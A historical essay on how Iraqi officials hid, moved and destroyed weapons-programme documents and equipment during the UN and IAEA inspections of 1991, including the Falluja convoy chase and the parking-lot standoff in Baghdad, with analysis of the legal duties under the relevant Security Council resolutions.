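# Iraqi Concealment and Removal of Documents During UNSCOM Inspections

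## What the United Nations required of Iraq and who enforced it

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove its army out in February 1991. As part of the cease-fire, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and sent inspectors to check that it did. The inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998, and a successor body carried out inspections there in 2002 and 2003. During the inspections, Iraqi officials moved, hid, took back and destroyed many documents about the weapons programmes.

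Documents mattered because much of the inspectors' work was accounting. A team that finds no missile at a depot cannot tell whether the army fired it years ago, scrapped it or moved it. Import contracts, production logs and destruction records can show what happened. If a programme has not yet built a weapon, documents may be a large part of the evidence.

Whether Iraq broke the law by burning or moving such papers depends on the wording of three Security Council resolutions and one exchange of letters, all from 1991.

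### The cease-fire terms

The main text is UN Security Council *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991. Cuba voted against it, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. States could therefore enforce the resolution's terms by military action, as Prados (1999) explained to the US Congress in *Iraq*.

Paragraph 8 covered Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, its stocks of agents, and the laboratories, factories and support facilities behind them. Iraq had to destroy all of these, hand them over or make them harmless "under international supervision". The same applied to ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and the plants that made and repaired them. Paragraph 12 set similar terms for nuclear weapons and also required Iraq to place all its weapon-usable nuclear material in the sole custody of the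 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Iraq first had to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything on the banned list within fifteen days, by 18 April. The Secretary-General had 45 days to write an inspection plan. Iraq then had 45 days from the Council's approval to hand over its chemical and biological items and to destroy its missiles under supervision. On that timetable, most of the work could have been over by early July 1991. According to *Iraq*, a Council on Foreign Relations background paper on the inspections, the UN expected the job to be quick and smooth. But Iraq's declarations were far from complete (it claimed to have no nuclear weapons capability), and inspectors were still at work seven years later.

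Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April in a letter from its foreign minister. The UN Security Council described the acceptance as irrevocable and unqualified, and on 11 April its president confirmed that the formal cease-fire was in effect.

Iraq stood to regain trade, which the Council had embargoed since August 1990. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, which in practice meant oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a scheme to compensate the victims of the invasion and had agreed that Iraq "has completed all actions contemplated in paragraphs 8 to 13". Partial compliance was not enough, so Iraq could give up every missile and still sell no oil if questions about its biological weapons remained open. Any one of the Council's five permanent members could also block the decision.

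Iraqi officials returned to this point for years. In October 1991, Abdul Amir al-Anbari, the ambassador to the UN, complained that his government had accepted Resolution 687 without a guarantee that the embargo would end, and that Iraqis were now hostages of "one or two States with veto power" (UN Security Council, *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting*, 1991). In talks in 1995, Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said Iraq would go on making sacrifices as long as it could see a benefit, by which he meant the implementation of paragraph 22 (United Nations, 1995).

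Sanctions would be lifted only if Iraq disarmed, and a full set of records was the best proof it could offer that it had finished doing so. But any document that revealed an undeclared weapon or plant showed that it had not, and delayed the day when oil sales could resume.

### Two inspectorates

The Council divided the inspections between two bodies. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), a subsidiary organ of the Council, solely to handle chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In a briefing, UNSCOM (1998) described its two objectives as getting rid of the existing banned weapons and making sure Iraq did not acquire more.

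The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that checks civilian nuclear programmes around the world, handled the nuclear work. It had held a safeguards agreement with Iraq since 1972, and it formed a special group, the IAEA Action Team, for the new work. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Dillon and Baute, describes the team's tasks as inspecting Iraq's nuclear capabilities, destroying or removing whatever could be used to design and make a weapon, and then monitoring compliance over the long term.

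Only UNSCOM could designate sites that Iraq had not declared, including nuclear ones, so the Action Team's nuclear inspectors needed its approval to visit them. UNSCOM also supplied the team with specialists, logistics and information.

The inspectors of both bodies were unarmed and could not force Iraq to comply, so they relied on the Security Council for enforcement. The Council's most serious formal step short of authorising force was to find Iraq in "material breach" of the cease-fire. Prados counts seven such findings between 1991 and 1993. After June 1993 Council members could no longer agree to use the phrase, which Prados attributes partly to a weakening consensus about making Iraq comply.

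### What inspectors could demand

The inspectors' powers in Iraq came mostly from an exchange of letters. On 6 May 1991 the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent Iraq a list of the rights and facilities UNSCOM would need, and on 17 May Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, agreed to it. The United Nations (1991) printed both letters in its *Juridical Yearbook*.

The list has twelve entries. Inspectors could enter and leave Iraq freely, travel inside it "without advance notice", and have unimpeded access to any site above or below ground, including several sites at once. They could photograph from the air, take samples out of the country and conduct interviews. UNSCOM or the IAEA had to tell Iraq which site a team was inspecting and who led it, but the letters set no minimum notice period. This allowed no-notice inspections, in which the inspected state learns the location only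 when the team arrives.

Inspectors could "request, receive, examine and copy any record, data or information" and "examine, retain, move or photograph" any item relevant to their work. The wording explicitly allowed them to copy records, but it gave the right to keep and remove things only for "items". A file is ordinarily an item, and on that reading inspectors could take the originals. A government could argue, however, that the drafters had put records in a separate category.

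On 24 September 1991, during a dispute over documents, the president of the Security Council restated that UNSCOM alone decided which documents, sites or materials were subject to inspection, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

Every entry on the list describes something inspectors may do and Iraq must allow, but none requires Iraq to preserve records that inspectors have not yet requested.

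### Whether Iraq had to keep its records

A preservation duty is an obligation not to move, alter or destroy evidence that inspectors may want to see. It differs from a duty to disclose or give access because it applies before anyone has asked for anything.

Resolution 687 does not require Iraq to preserve records, and its section on weapons does not mention records, documents or archives. The closest it comes is the phrase "under international supervision" in paragraph 8. If Iraq could destroy its weapons only under supervision, it could not lawfully destroy them alone and had to keep them and its factories intact until inspectors came. But the phrase applies to weapons, components and facilities, not records. One could perhaps stretch "support facilities" to include an archive building, but hardly a box of papers in a truck.

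After Iraq obstructed inspectors in June 1991, the UN Security Council tightened its terms, unanimously adopting *Resolution 707 (1991)* on 15 August. Among other demands, paragraph 3 required Iraq to open to inspectors "any and all areas, facilities, equipment, records and means of transportation". It also required Iraq to stop any attempt at concealment and "any movement or destruction of any material or equipment" belonging to its weapons programmes. This ban did not explicitly mention records, although the access clause did.

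The IAEA's *Plan de contrôle et de vérification continus du respect par l'Iraq* (1991) reproduces the demands of paragraph 3 in French. In this version, the verbs for concealing, moving and destroying all share one object, *tout matériel ou équipement*, and *matériel* usually means hardware. This rules out a reading that the English might allow, in which "any attempt to conceal" stands alone and covers hiding anything, including papers. The French also includes a condition that the UN's short English summary of the resolution omits. Iraq could move or destroy equipment if it first notified UNSCOM and got its consent.

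One clause lists both equipment and records, while the next mentions only "material or equipment", which suggests that the drafters left out records deliberately. But a right to see every record is of little use if Iraq may burn the records just before an inspection. A government that has burned its records can hardly give the "full, final and complete disclosure" that the Council demanded in the same paragraph, and "material" can mean written material.

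These arguments from purpose are strong when an inspector has asked for a file or Iraqi officials can see a team coming to collect it, but much weaker when someone burned the file months earlier in an office nobody had named for inspection. The fairest reading is probably that Iraq had an express duty to preserve hardware from 15 August 1991, and at most an implied duty to preserve documents.

The Security Council condemned Iraq for obstructing inspectors who were carrying documents in September 1991 but, as Prados notes, did not call this a material breach. It did use that term for the confrontations over access in the summer of 1991, and again when Iraq refused to let inspectors destroy missile equipment in early 1992. This is thin evidence about the law, because diplomats choose such words for many reasons, but it fits a reading in which Iraq's obligations were weaker for documents than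 for missiles.

### Monitoring for the long term

Destroying the weapons that existed in 1991 would not stop Iraq from making new ones, so paragraph 10 of Resolution 687 called for lasting monitoring. On 11 October 1991, *Security Council resolution 715 (1991)* approved two monitoring plans, one from UNSCOM and one from the IAEA.

The IAEA plan gave Iraq 30 days to supply inventories of its nuclear material, of the equipment on a control list, and of every site where nuclear work had taken place or could take place. Iraq also had to list every site with an electricity supply above 10 megawatts, presumably because enriching uranium can take a lot of power, and to describe any new nuclear installation 180 days before starting to build it. UNSCOM's plan was similar, relying on regular inspections and an inventory of "dual-purpose" items, which had both permitted and banned uses. Inspectors would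 then track these items (United Nations, 1994).

These duties require Iraq to create new records and keep them current, but they don't protect old ones. The IAEA plan repeats the ban on concealing, moving and destroying "material or equipment" without adding documents, even though inspectors and Iraqi officials had already clashed over papers by the time of the vote. Eleven years later, the Council returned to the problem of evidence leaving a site in Resolution 1441, which gave inspectors the power to freeze a site.

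Al-Anbari criticized UNSCOM's plan at length before the vote. One of his objections was that an annex let the commission "secure any site" and seize any material or other item. He asked whether the inspectors would arrive on tanks. He was hostile to the plan, but the question was fair, because unarmed inspectors would find it hard to secure a building against its guards.

He also compared Resolution 687 to a mythical tree that kept sprouting branches unrelated to it. Sir David Hannay, the British ambassador, replied that in his experience as a gardener, branches usually belong to their tree. The disagreement affects whether Iraq had a duty to keep evidence before 15 August 1991. One can argue that it did, from the start, if the later demands only spelled out what Iraq had owed since April. If each demand was new, the ban does not cover anything Iraq moved or burned before that date.

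UNSCOM records that Iraq declared both monitoring plans unlawful that same month and said it was not ready to comply. The first declarations under UNSCOM's plan had been due on 10 November 1991, according to a later United Nations report. Iraq accepted Resolution 715 on 26 November 1993 (United Nations, 1994), just over two years after that deadline.

### The Iraqi organisations

On the Iraqi side, the Military Industrialization Commission (MIC) ran the state's weapons production. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein, headed it for years. Petrochemical 3 (PC-3) was the cover name of the secret nuclear weapons programme. The Special Security Organization was the security service closest to the presidency, and UNSCOM came to hold it responsible for much of the concealment. The Special Republican Guard was the elite military force that protected the president, his palaces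 and the capital.

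## Sites cleared before inspectors arrived, April to July 1991

On 4 April 1991, the day after the Security Council adopted Resolution 687 and two days before Iraq accepted it, a "high-level Committee" sent the Al Atheer plant a directive on how to hide its true activities. Iraq had built the plant to design and make a nuclear weapon. UNSCOM learned of the directive only in 1995, when it turned up among thousands of pages of documents at a chicken farm. UNSCOM described it to the Council in a 1998 briefing, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008). According to the briefing, the concealment covered every type of banned weapon.

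By 1998 Iraq was blaming the concealment on Hussein Kamel, the former head of its weapons industry, who had defected in 1995. In Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi's *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (1998), the presidential adviser Amir al-Saadi said that Kamel and other individuals had kept documents and materials without the government's knowledge. A directive from a committee is hard to reconcile with that account. The directive came from a collection that Iraq itself had handed over, so it is unlikely to be an enemy's forgery. The committee could still have answered to one powerful man, and the directive alone does not show who gave the order. It does show that officials were planning to hide part of the weapons programme before Iraq promised to give it up.

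On 18 April Iraq told the UN that it had nothing to declare under the nuclear terms of the resolution. Maurizio Zifferero, head of the IAEA Action Team, wrote the next day to ask for clarification. On 27 April Iraq declared some nuclear material and facilities, mainly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad.

### What the first team found at Tuwaitha

The first nuclear inspectors reached Iraq in mid-May, six weeks after the resolution. Demetrius Perricos of the IAEA led the team of about 35 people, who spent most of their time at Tuwaitha. Leslie Thorne, an Action Team member who led a later inspection, wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that coalition bombs had hit every important building at the site dead centre.

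Half the team looked for the nuclear fuel that the IAEA had been checking twice a year before the war. At the height of the bombing, the Iraqis had moved highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, out of the centre and buried it in pits on farmland. They readily showed the inspectors the pits and helped them take measurements. The IAEA already knew this material existed, so Iraq had little to gain by hiding it.

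The other half of the team tried to work out what Iraq had used the buildings for, but they had been stripped of equipment. In one area, the inspectors saw signs that buildings had been wrecked further after the bombing and that debris from elsewhere had been scattered to cover traces of earlier work. They also saw signs of burned records inside and outside the buildings. In almost every case the files had disappeared, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991).

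An organised clear-out is much more likely than bombing to explain the burned paper, because files were missing almost everywhere and people had spread rubble. The burned paper alone does not prove that anyone destroyed records deliberately, since bombs also start fires. Thorne does not date the burning. If it happened in the spring, it came months before Resolution 707 expressly banned Iraq from moving or destroying weapons equipment.

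The clearing continued after the first team left. Iraq said it had used Tuwaitha's building 80 for plasma physics and for making magnets. By May, workers had removed almost everything from it, including a very strong reinforced-concrete floor, and left two magnets on a heap of debris. When the second team came in late June, the whole site was level ground. Almost nothing remained of building 85, which Iraq described as a chemical engineering laboratory. At Al Hamath, a workshop just outside the centre, workers had emptied two buildings that the war had not damaged. An Iraqi military escort said the workshop was for truck maintenance, and Iraqi officials later called it a machine shop.

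Some evidence was too big to hide. Building 80 had a 7.4-megawatt electricity supply, far more than a building of its size and stated purpose needed. One of the cranes at Al Hamath was strongly magnetised. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, one building had a supply of more than 100 megawatts but none of the metal-shaping equipment that a transformer factory needs.

The inspectors could infer from these clues what kind of work Iraq had been doing, but not how far it had progressed. The IAEA could not determine exactly how much enriched uranium Iraq had produced, but put the maximum at 3 kilograms, assuming that five machines had run at Tuwaitha for up to two years. Operating logs could have provided the actual figure.

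### The buried discs

Shortly before the first inspection, analysts studying US satellite photographs saw Iraqis burying a large amount of material beside Tuwaitha. They assumed this was a cleanup of bomb damage and did not alert the inspectors. As the inspection team was leaving, the analysts saw the Iraqis dig up the objects and move them. One analyst remembered the objects' unusual shapes from a bombed site outside Baghdad that nobody had linked to nuclear work. David Kay, an American deputy leader of the Action Team, gave this account in an oral history, *Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin, 2000).

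The objects were disc-shaped magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, and a bomb needs a much higher share of the lighter uranium-235. A calutron turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and sends it through a magnetic field. The heavier atoms follow a wider curve than the lighter ones, so separate collectors can catch each kind. The United States used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, then replaced them with a more efficient method. Kay said the head scientist of the Iraqi programme chose them partly because nobody would be looking for them.

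A second team flew to Baghdad on 22 June to find the discs. Zifferero led it, Kay was a member, and Robert Gallucci, the American deputy head of UNSCOM, went with them. The IAEA wanted to show Iraqi officials the satellite photographs, but the US government would not allow it. The inspectors expected the officials to say they did not know what the team meant and to ask for proof. Kay recalled that the team got that answer at a late-night meeting with the foreign minister.

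### Three days at Abu Ghraib

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, had told the inspectors to give Iraq at least 24 hours' notice of each site, and 48 if possible. The agency had never carried out a surprise inspection before the war. But the letters of May 1991 did not require notice, so the IAEA was giving up an advantage.

The warning for the first site was shorter than under Blix's rule. The inspectors named the site, a military zone at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, at the late-night meeting and set out for it the next morning, 23 June. Their Iraqi escorts drove them straight past it. According to *Robert Gallucci* (Gallucci and Sutterlin, 1998), an assistant following the route with a map and compass noticed, and the inspectors had to argue for some time before the driver would stop and turn back.

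Officials let the team into one site in the zone and kept it out of others. At one camp the inspectors could hear equipment moving behind the fence. Kay and two colleagues drove around the perimeter, climbed onto the roof of their Land Rover and photographed objects shaped like the equipment they were looking for. Iraq refused entry again on 25 June and let the team in on the morning of 26 June, but by then the equipment was gone. A caption in UN Photo's *UN Team Carries out Inspections* gives the same dates.

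The UN Security Council met in New York that evening. According to its *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991), the US delegate said that Iraqi crews had been "frantically removing the equipment" while officials kept the inspectors out. The delegate added that the team at one point had to move aside to let heavy moving equipment into the site.

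Al-Anbari, the Iraqi ambassador, blamed practical problems. He said that the inspectors had come during the Feast of the Sacrifice, that the war had destroyed Iraq's communications, and that the officer in charge had no orders to admit them to a Defence Ministry site. He also argued that if Iraq had wanted to remove banned material, it would not have waited more than 80 days after the resolution.

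The practical problems may well have been real, and they explain why a gate stayed shut, but as the British delegate pointed out, they do not explain why people behind it were working through the holiday to clear the site. The argument about the 80 days also fails, because Iraq had not waited. The satellite photographs showed that it had already buried the discs once and moved them in May.

The delegates also disagreed about the length of the delay. The French delegate counted four lost days and al-Anbari counted one. The inspectors entered three days after the first refusal, which makes four days if the first and last are both counted. Al-Anbari's figure is right only if the count starts with the second refusal.

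### The convoy at Falluja

Blix then called Zifferero and several others home, leaving Kay in charge of five or six people, with orders to keep pressing. Kay had concluded that if the Iraqis knew the day before where the team was going, they would either move the equipment or find a reason to refuse entry. The hotel rooms were bugged, so the inspectors talked it over while walking beside noisy roads. Some wanted to arrive at a site unannounced, and others wanted to give up and leave.

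US intelligence found the equipment again, at a base a little beyond the area where the team had been working. When the escorts asked that evening where the team was going the next day, Kay said it was going "toward" a base it had already visited, hoping they would hear "to". On the morning of 28 June the escorts drove in front. Kay's driver went about 300 metres past the right gate, turned back across the grass between the carriageways and stopped at the entrance with no escort in sight.

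The Iraqis knew roughly which way the team was heading, but this still counts as a no-notice inspection, and Thorne describes it as one.

The guard would not open the gate. The base commander also refused, but said there was nothing to see and that the inspectors were welcome to watch from a water tower inside the fence. Kay thought the commander believed this, because the security services had not told him what they had brought onto the base. Some of the inspectors climbed the tower with binoculars and a video camera. About ninety seconds into their recording, large dust clouds rose at the back of the base as a column of heavy vehicles drove out. There was a small emergency exit at the back that the satellite pictures did not show. The photo analysts had assured Kay that the base had three gates at the front and no way out at the back.

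Some of the inspectors chased the column in a vehicle. It was already several miles away, and they had to wind through village markets to reach the motorway. When they caught up, they found tank transporters with their loading ramps unsecured and equipment only partly covered. Several vehicles had stalled in the rush. The inspectors photographed coils, vacuum chambers and pole pieces, the massive steel parts that shape a calutron's magnetic field.

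Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, said in a statement that Iraqi soldiers fired into the air and tried to seize the cameras. His statement appears in the Wireless File's *U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad* (1991), a US government news report. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991), issued the same day, also mentions the shots and adds that the soldiers had ignored Kay's request not to move any vehicles or equipment before the inspection.

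Accounts of the day differ in several details:

- **The number of vehicles.** Kay remembered more than 85, and Thorne wrote of nearly a hundred. Both would be right if there were about 90 or 95.
- **The number of inspectors.** Kay said that he sent three people up the tower and three after the trucks. Thorne has two in each group.
- **The place.** UNSCOM's 1998 briefing puts the photographs of 28 June at Abu Ghraib. Ekeus named Falluja on the day itself, as did the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) that September. A UN Photo (1991) caption dated 28 June shows Kay protesting at the "Fallujah Military Transport Command". Falluja is almost certainly right, and the briefing probably ran two sites together.
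- **Entry to the base.** The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the team forced its way in. Kay and the Security Council both describe a refusal, and apart from the water tower there is no sign that anyone got past the gate.

### Notice time and removal time

The three cases can be set side by side.

| Site | Warning before the team arrived | Delay at the gate | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
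| Tuwaitha, May | Six weeks | None | Stripped buildings, missing files |
| Abu Ghraib, 23 to 26 June | One night | Three days | An empty site |
| Falluja, 28 June | None | The team never got in | A convoy on its way out |

Iraq's delay in admitting inspectors to Abu Ghraib hindered the inspection more than the advance notice did. Inspectors saw the equipment during their first attempts to enter, so one night's notice had not given Iraq enough time to clear it, but three more days did. If Iraq had opened the gates on 23 June, the team would probably have found what it came for.

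Inspectors arrived at Falluja without notice, but the Iraqis still got the equipment out, probably because it was already on trucks. Ekeus said that the inspectors saw loaded trucks at the base, and nobody could have loaded 90 heavy vehicles during an argument at the gate. The drivers only had to start the engines and leave. Even inspections without notice can't prevent this unless inspectors reach every exit before the drivers do.

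Posting two inspectors at each of the four exits would have taken eight people. Kay had about six, and he did not know the fourth exit existed. More inspectors would have given him a better view of the convoy, but they could not have stopped it, because they were unarmed and the soldiers ignored his request.

Photographs were enough to identify the cargo at Falluja because an expert could look at a calutron part and know what the machine was for. A photograph of a truck full of files would not have shown what the files contained. Files are also much easier to get rid of, since a box of papers fits in a car and burns in minutes. Satellites could see the cranes and tank transporters Iraq needed to move the calutron magnets, and when the Iraqis later tried to blow up some of the magnets, the metal proved too thick.

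### The declaration of 7 July

Before the chase, Gallucci had left Iraq to argue in person that Iraq was obstructing the team. He later said the newspaper stories about trucks chasing trucks had won UNSCOM the political support that brought in money, and had persuaded US intelligence agencies that the inspectors were worth helping.

The Council condemned Iraq on 28 June and sent Blix, Ekeus and a senior UN disarmament official to Baghdad. Iraq promised them immediate access to sites. The United Nations chronology records that it also conceded a right to stop and inspect moving vehicles, which on paper covered convoys like the one that had driven away.

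According to a UN Photo caption, inspectors examined a truck from the Falluja convoy several days later and found nothing suspicious on it. The delegation reported that Iraq's response on the missing objects fell short of the Council's demands, but also that three other inspection teams had no complaints about access (UN Security Council, 1991). Iraq was not obstructing every team, which makes al-Anbari's explanation of poor communications and missing orders less convincing.

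Iraq said in 1996 that it had set up a special committee on 30 June 1991, two days after the chase, to decide what to do about the weapons and material it had kept. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, chaired the committee, which decided to declare the nuclear programme. UNSCOM understood that the committee also ordered the secret destruction of other weapons, which began within days.

On 7 July Iraq handed over the declaration, admitting to substantial work on calutrons and lesser work on gas centrifuges and chemical enrichment. It also disclosed laboratory experiments in separating plutonium, another material for bombs. Inspectors learned of nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. A third team, which had arrived that week, spent the rest of its visit checking the declaration, mostly at desert sites where the Iraqis had buried the equipment.

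Even then Iraq maintained that it had kept to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It did not admit to research on a nuclear weapon until 14 October. A week later, more than six months after the directive, it acknowledged the purpose of Al Atheer.

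## The Baghdad parking-lot standoff, September 1991

By September 1991 Iraq had admitted to enriching uranium but still denied working on a bomb. The inspectors did not believe the denial. In the oral history by Kay and Sutterlin, Kay recalled meeting Jaffar, the physicist who ran the nuclear programme, close to midnight on an earlier mission. As the inspectors prepared to leave, Jaffar said that Iraq could have made a nuclear weapon if it had wanted to, and explained in detail how. Kay thought some of the details could not have come from a book. But Iraq could deny the conversation, so the inspectors needed documents.

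The IAEA planned its sixth inspection, from 22 to 30 September, around finding documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons program. David Kay led a team of about 40 people, and Robert Gallucci, the deputy head of UNSCOM, went with him.

### Planning a search for documents

US intelligence had found new signs of a weapons programme, and the government passed some of them to Gallucci. According to Thorne, the leads pointed to two buildings in central Baghdad that had secretly housed the programme. Gallucci later declined to discuss human sources, so it is unclear whether an informant was involved.

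He gave his fullest account of the mission in December 2002 to The Hoya, the student newspaper at Georgetown University, where he was then a dean. The organisers assembled a special team in Washington, including a few people from the IAEA and specialists in planning building searches. The team then rehearsed in Bahrain with mock inspections, using video cameras and two sets of radios. They expected the Iraqis to listen in on one set and kept the other, which the Iraqis could not intercept, for important messages. Kay also favoured starting from Bahrain because he thought inspectors who simply met at a hotel and set off never became a team.

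On his missions, Kay carried papers designating a site for inspection that Ekeus had already signed. They needed only Kay's signature to become official, so he could designate a site when he arrived at its gate.

The team had also fixed several weaknesses from June, when Iraqi escorts had led the way. By September the inspectors drove their own vehicles. They told the Iraqis that they would carry out an inspection the next day, but not where. In the oral history by Gallucci and Sutterlin, Gallucci said the team asked the escorts to be at the hotel at 5.30 a.m., and the escorts objected that it would be dark. The inspectors started even earlier. When the escorts asked where they were going, the inspectors told them to follow.

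Some of the team were already at the building to make sure nothing happened to it beforehand. Others covered the exits with small video cameras and could have filmed anyone carrying files out, though they could not have stopped them.

### The bombed building, 23 September

Coalition bombs had torn a whole wall off the building, leaving an open drop from about the eighth floor, and the lifts were out of use. The team searched for hours. In mid-morning Gallucci heard over the secure radio that someone had found what they were looking for. A chest of documents labelled top secret was brought up from the basement to the parking lot. Much of the writing was in Arabic, but Gallucci had seen enough weapon designs to recognise the drawings and charts.

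Thorne attributes the find to an Iraqi security lapse. The lapse was strange because Iraqi officials had been clearing nuclear sites since the spring and had had almost three months since the chase at Falluja to think about where inspectors might look next. They may have assumed that nobody would search a ruin.

A senior Iraqi scientist came to the building that day. Gallucci remembered his name as "Jabar" and thought he was the man behind the nuclear programme, so he was very probably Jaffar. Gallucci said that Iraqi officials always needed approval from their superiors before they did anything important. This may explain why they did not take the papers until the evening, although the inspectors had found them in the morning.

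Gallucci had begun to worry that the Iraqis would seize the evidence, so he used the delay to arrange for some of the most incriminating material to leave the parking lot during the day. He has refused to say how, and he did not name the papers. What he had been reading that day seemed to show that Iraq was building a trigger for a nuclear weapon. Thorne describes the most important document of the inspection as a progress report that covered, among other subjects, a device that starts the chain reaction in a bomb. Because the two descriptions match, the material Gallucci got out may well have been this report or pages from it.

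Before the team could leave that evening, Iraqi officials shoved the inspectors aside and took all the documents they had. European Stars and Stripes (1991) reported the next day that soldiers had taken the papers and that Iraq had detained the team for more than 12 hours. Officials woke the inspectors in the middle of the night and gave the documents back, but significant parts were missing.

Returning an incomplete set let Iraq say that it had given back the papers, while the inspectors could identify the gaps only from photographs, notes or memory. An inventory of every page, made as the chest was opened, would have let them check the returned papers reliably, but they did not know whether they had time to make one.

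The seizure on 23 September was also a clearer breach than anything Iraq had done with documents in the spring. Whoever burned files at Tuwaitha could argue that no inspector had asked for them yet. In September, the inspectors had already found the papers and were holding them when Iraqi officials took them away and removed pages. Resolution 707, adopted five weeks earlier, required Iraq to give inspectors access to records, and even a narrow reading of that duty covers papers they were already holding.

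### The PC-3 headquarters, 24 September

The next morning the team began searching another building, the headquarters of PC-3, and found more incriminating papers, including staff records. As the inspectors were finishing, the men who had taken the documents the evening before approached them again.

This time Kay and Gallucci told everyone to put the papers inside their clothes. To recover the papers, the Iraqis would have had to strip some 40 foreign inspectors in a parking lot. Instead, they told the team that it could not leave.

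Kay put it slightly differently in a PBS documentary, saying that the Iraqis forced the team out of the building and told them they were free to go, but without the documents. Gallucci's account of the following days supports this. Every day officials asked whether the inspectors wanted to leave, and they answered that they did, with the documents. So Iraq was stopping the documents from leaving, and held the inspectors only as long as they insisted on keeping them. Gallucci was unsure what to call it, and in 1998 settled for "hostage or whatever you want to call the parking lot tour". The president of the Security Council called it a detention, which seems fair, because the inspectors had a right to the documents and leaving without them would have meant giving up the inspection.

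The documentary's narrator also says that the Iraqis took away the originals and that the inspectors kept photographs. This appears to conflict with UNSCOM's record that Iraq let the team leave with the documents. The film probably conflates two days. Iraq did take away the originals from the bombed building and did not return all of them, but the inspectors kept the set from the PC-3 headquarters.

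The accounts also differ on where the parking lot was. Thorne places it outside the PC-3 headquarters, while the Los Angeles Times places it at Iraq's atomic energy commission. These are probably the same place, since PC-3 was part of the commission.

### Four nights in a parking lot

Thorne's chronology dates the standoff from 24 to 28 September, or four nights. Elsewhere his article gives three days and nights, UNSCOM counts four days, and Gallucci remembered four days and five nights. Gallucci may have been including the night of 23 September, when the Iraqis held the team at the bombed building.

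The inspectors could stay because they carried plenty of food and bottled water on every inspection. Gallucci slept on the roof of a four-wheel-drive vehicle with a packet of macaroni and cheese for a pillow. The daytime temperature was over 100 degrees Fahrenheit, and the medical officer warned that people would fall ill if they did not wash. So the inspectors lined up, undressed and sprayed each other with undrinkable water.

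The inspectors could also talk to the outside world. Kay set up a satellite telephone whenever his teams stopped. Few people owned one in 1991, and he found that just threatening to call the Security Council unnerved officials. When soldiers at Falluja fired shots in June, he had called Ekeus because he believed that only the Council or luck could protect his team. In the parking lot, the inspectors were in constant contact with UN headquarters and the US government. Television cameras carried the scene around the world.

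The team had its own vehicles and the same equipment on 23 September, but the Iraqis still took the contents of the chest by force that evening. The equipment mattered much more the next day because the inspectors kept the documents under their clothes. Iraq could then get them only by assaulting the team in view of the whole world or by waiting for it to give up. The team's food, water and telephones made waiting unlikely to work.

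Pressure from the Security Council ended the standoff. The Council had already been in dispute with Iraq that month, after Iraq blocked a team that planned to use UN helicopters. On 23 September the Council's president criticised Iraq for not accepting Resolution 707 unconditionally. On 24 September, the day Iraq stopped inspectors from leaving with some of its records, he made a statement about the detention. That same day, according to UNSCOM, the Council noted a letter from Iraq that it took to be an unconditional acceptance of the resolution, which required Iraq to give inspectors access to all its records.

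Iraq let the team go after the Council's president issued a further statement threatening enforcement action by its members. The Gulf War had ended only seven months earlier, and Gallucci thought the threat of renewed fighting was real. He concluded in 2002 that inspectors in trouble should be able to go back to the Council and get support from France, Russia and China as well as the United States and Britain. In later years, inspectors often lacked that united support.

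Iraq's one condition for the release was that the inspectors tell it which documents they were taking. The inspectors agreed at once. This was a small concession for getting the papers out, but it had some value to Iraq. Kay said that Iraqi officials routinely fitted their answers to what they thought the inspectors knew. If they believed a team had evidence of a certain quantity of something, they admitted to that quantity. From a list of the documents, officials could work out what they could still deny.

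### Iraq's complaints

On the day the standoff began, Iraq's ambassador wrote to the president of the Security Council. According to the UN library's summary of the *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (United Nations, 1991), the ambassador complained that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff.

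The Council president effectively replied in a statement the same day, repeating that UNSCOM alone decided which documents were subject to inspection. Gallucci answered more broadly, citing Resolution 687, when Sutterlin asked him what right the team had to seize files from a government office.

Iraq's complaint was legally weak because the letters of May 1991 plainly allowed the team to copy records. Iraq would have had a stronger case if it had objected to the team taking originals, which the letters did not plainly allow.

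Staff files were also relevant to the search. A payroll shows how many people a programme employs, and their professions show what they are working on. Nuclear inspectors had reason to be interested in the people Iraq called industrial and metallurgical staff, because to make the core of a bomb, a country has to turn uranium into metal, then cast and machine it.

The complaint still reflected a real worry. The files named individuals, and Kay acknowledged that what inspectors learned in Iraq went to national governments as well as to the UN and the IAEA. A scientist on the payroll had reason to fear being listed by a foreign intelligence service. Rules on who could see the names would have addressed that concern. The concern did not justify keeping the files from the inspectors, and Iraq raised it only after they had found the files.

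When Gallucci returned to Baghdad with Ekeus about a week later, he learned that Tariq Aziz wanted to file a protest because the inspectors had undressed to shower. Gallucci considered the complaint outrageous. Aziz also called Kay a CIA agent, after the team had reported its findings to the US State Department by satellite telephone from the parking lot. This accusation had more substance. The Los Angeles Times reported that the United Nations later officially apologised over the matter. For years afterwards, Iraq continued to accuse inspectors of working for foreign intelligence services.

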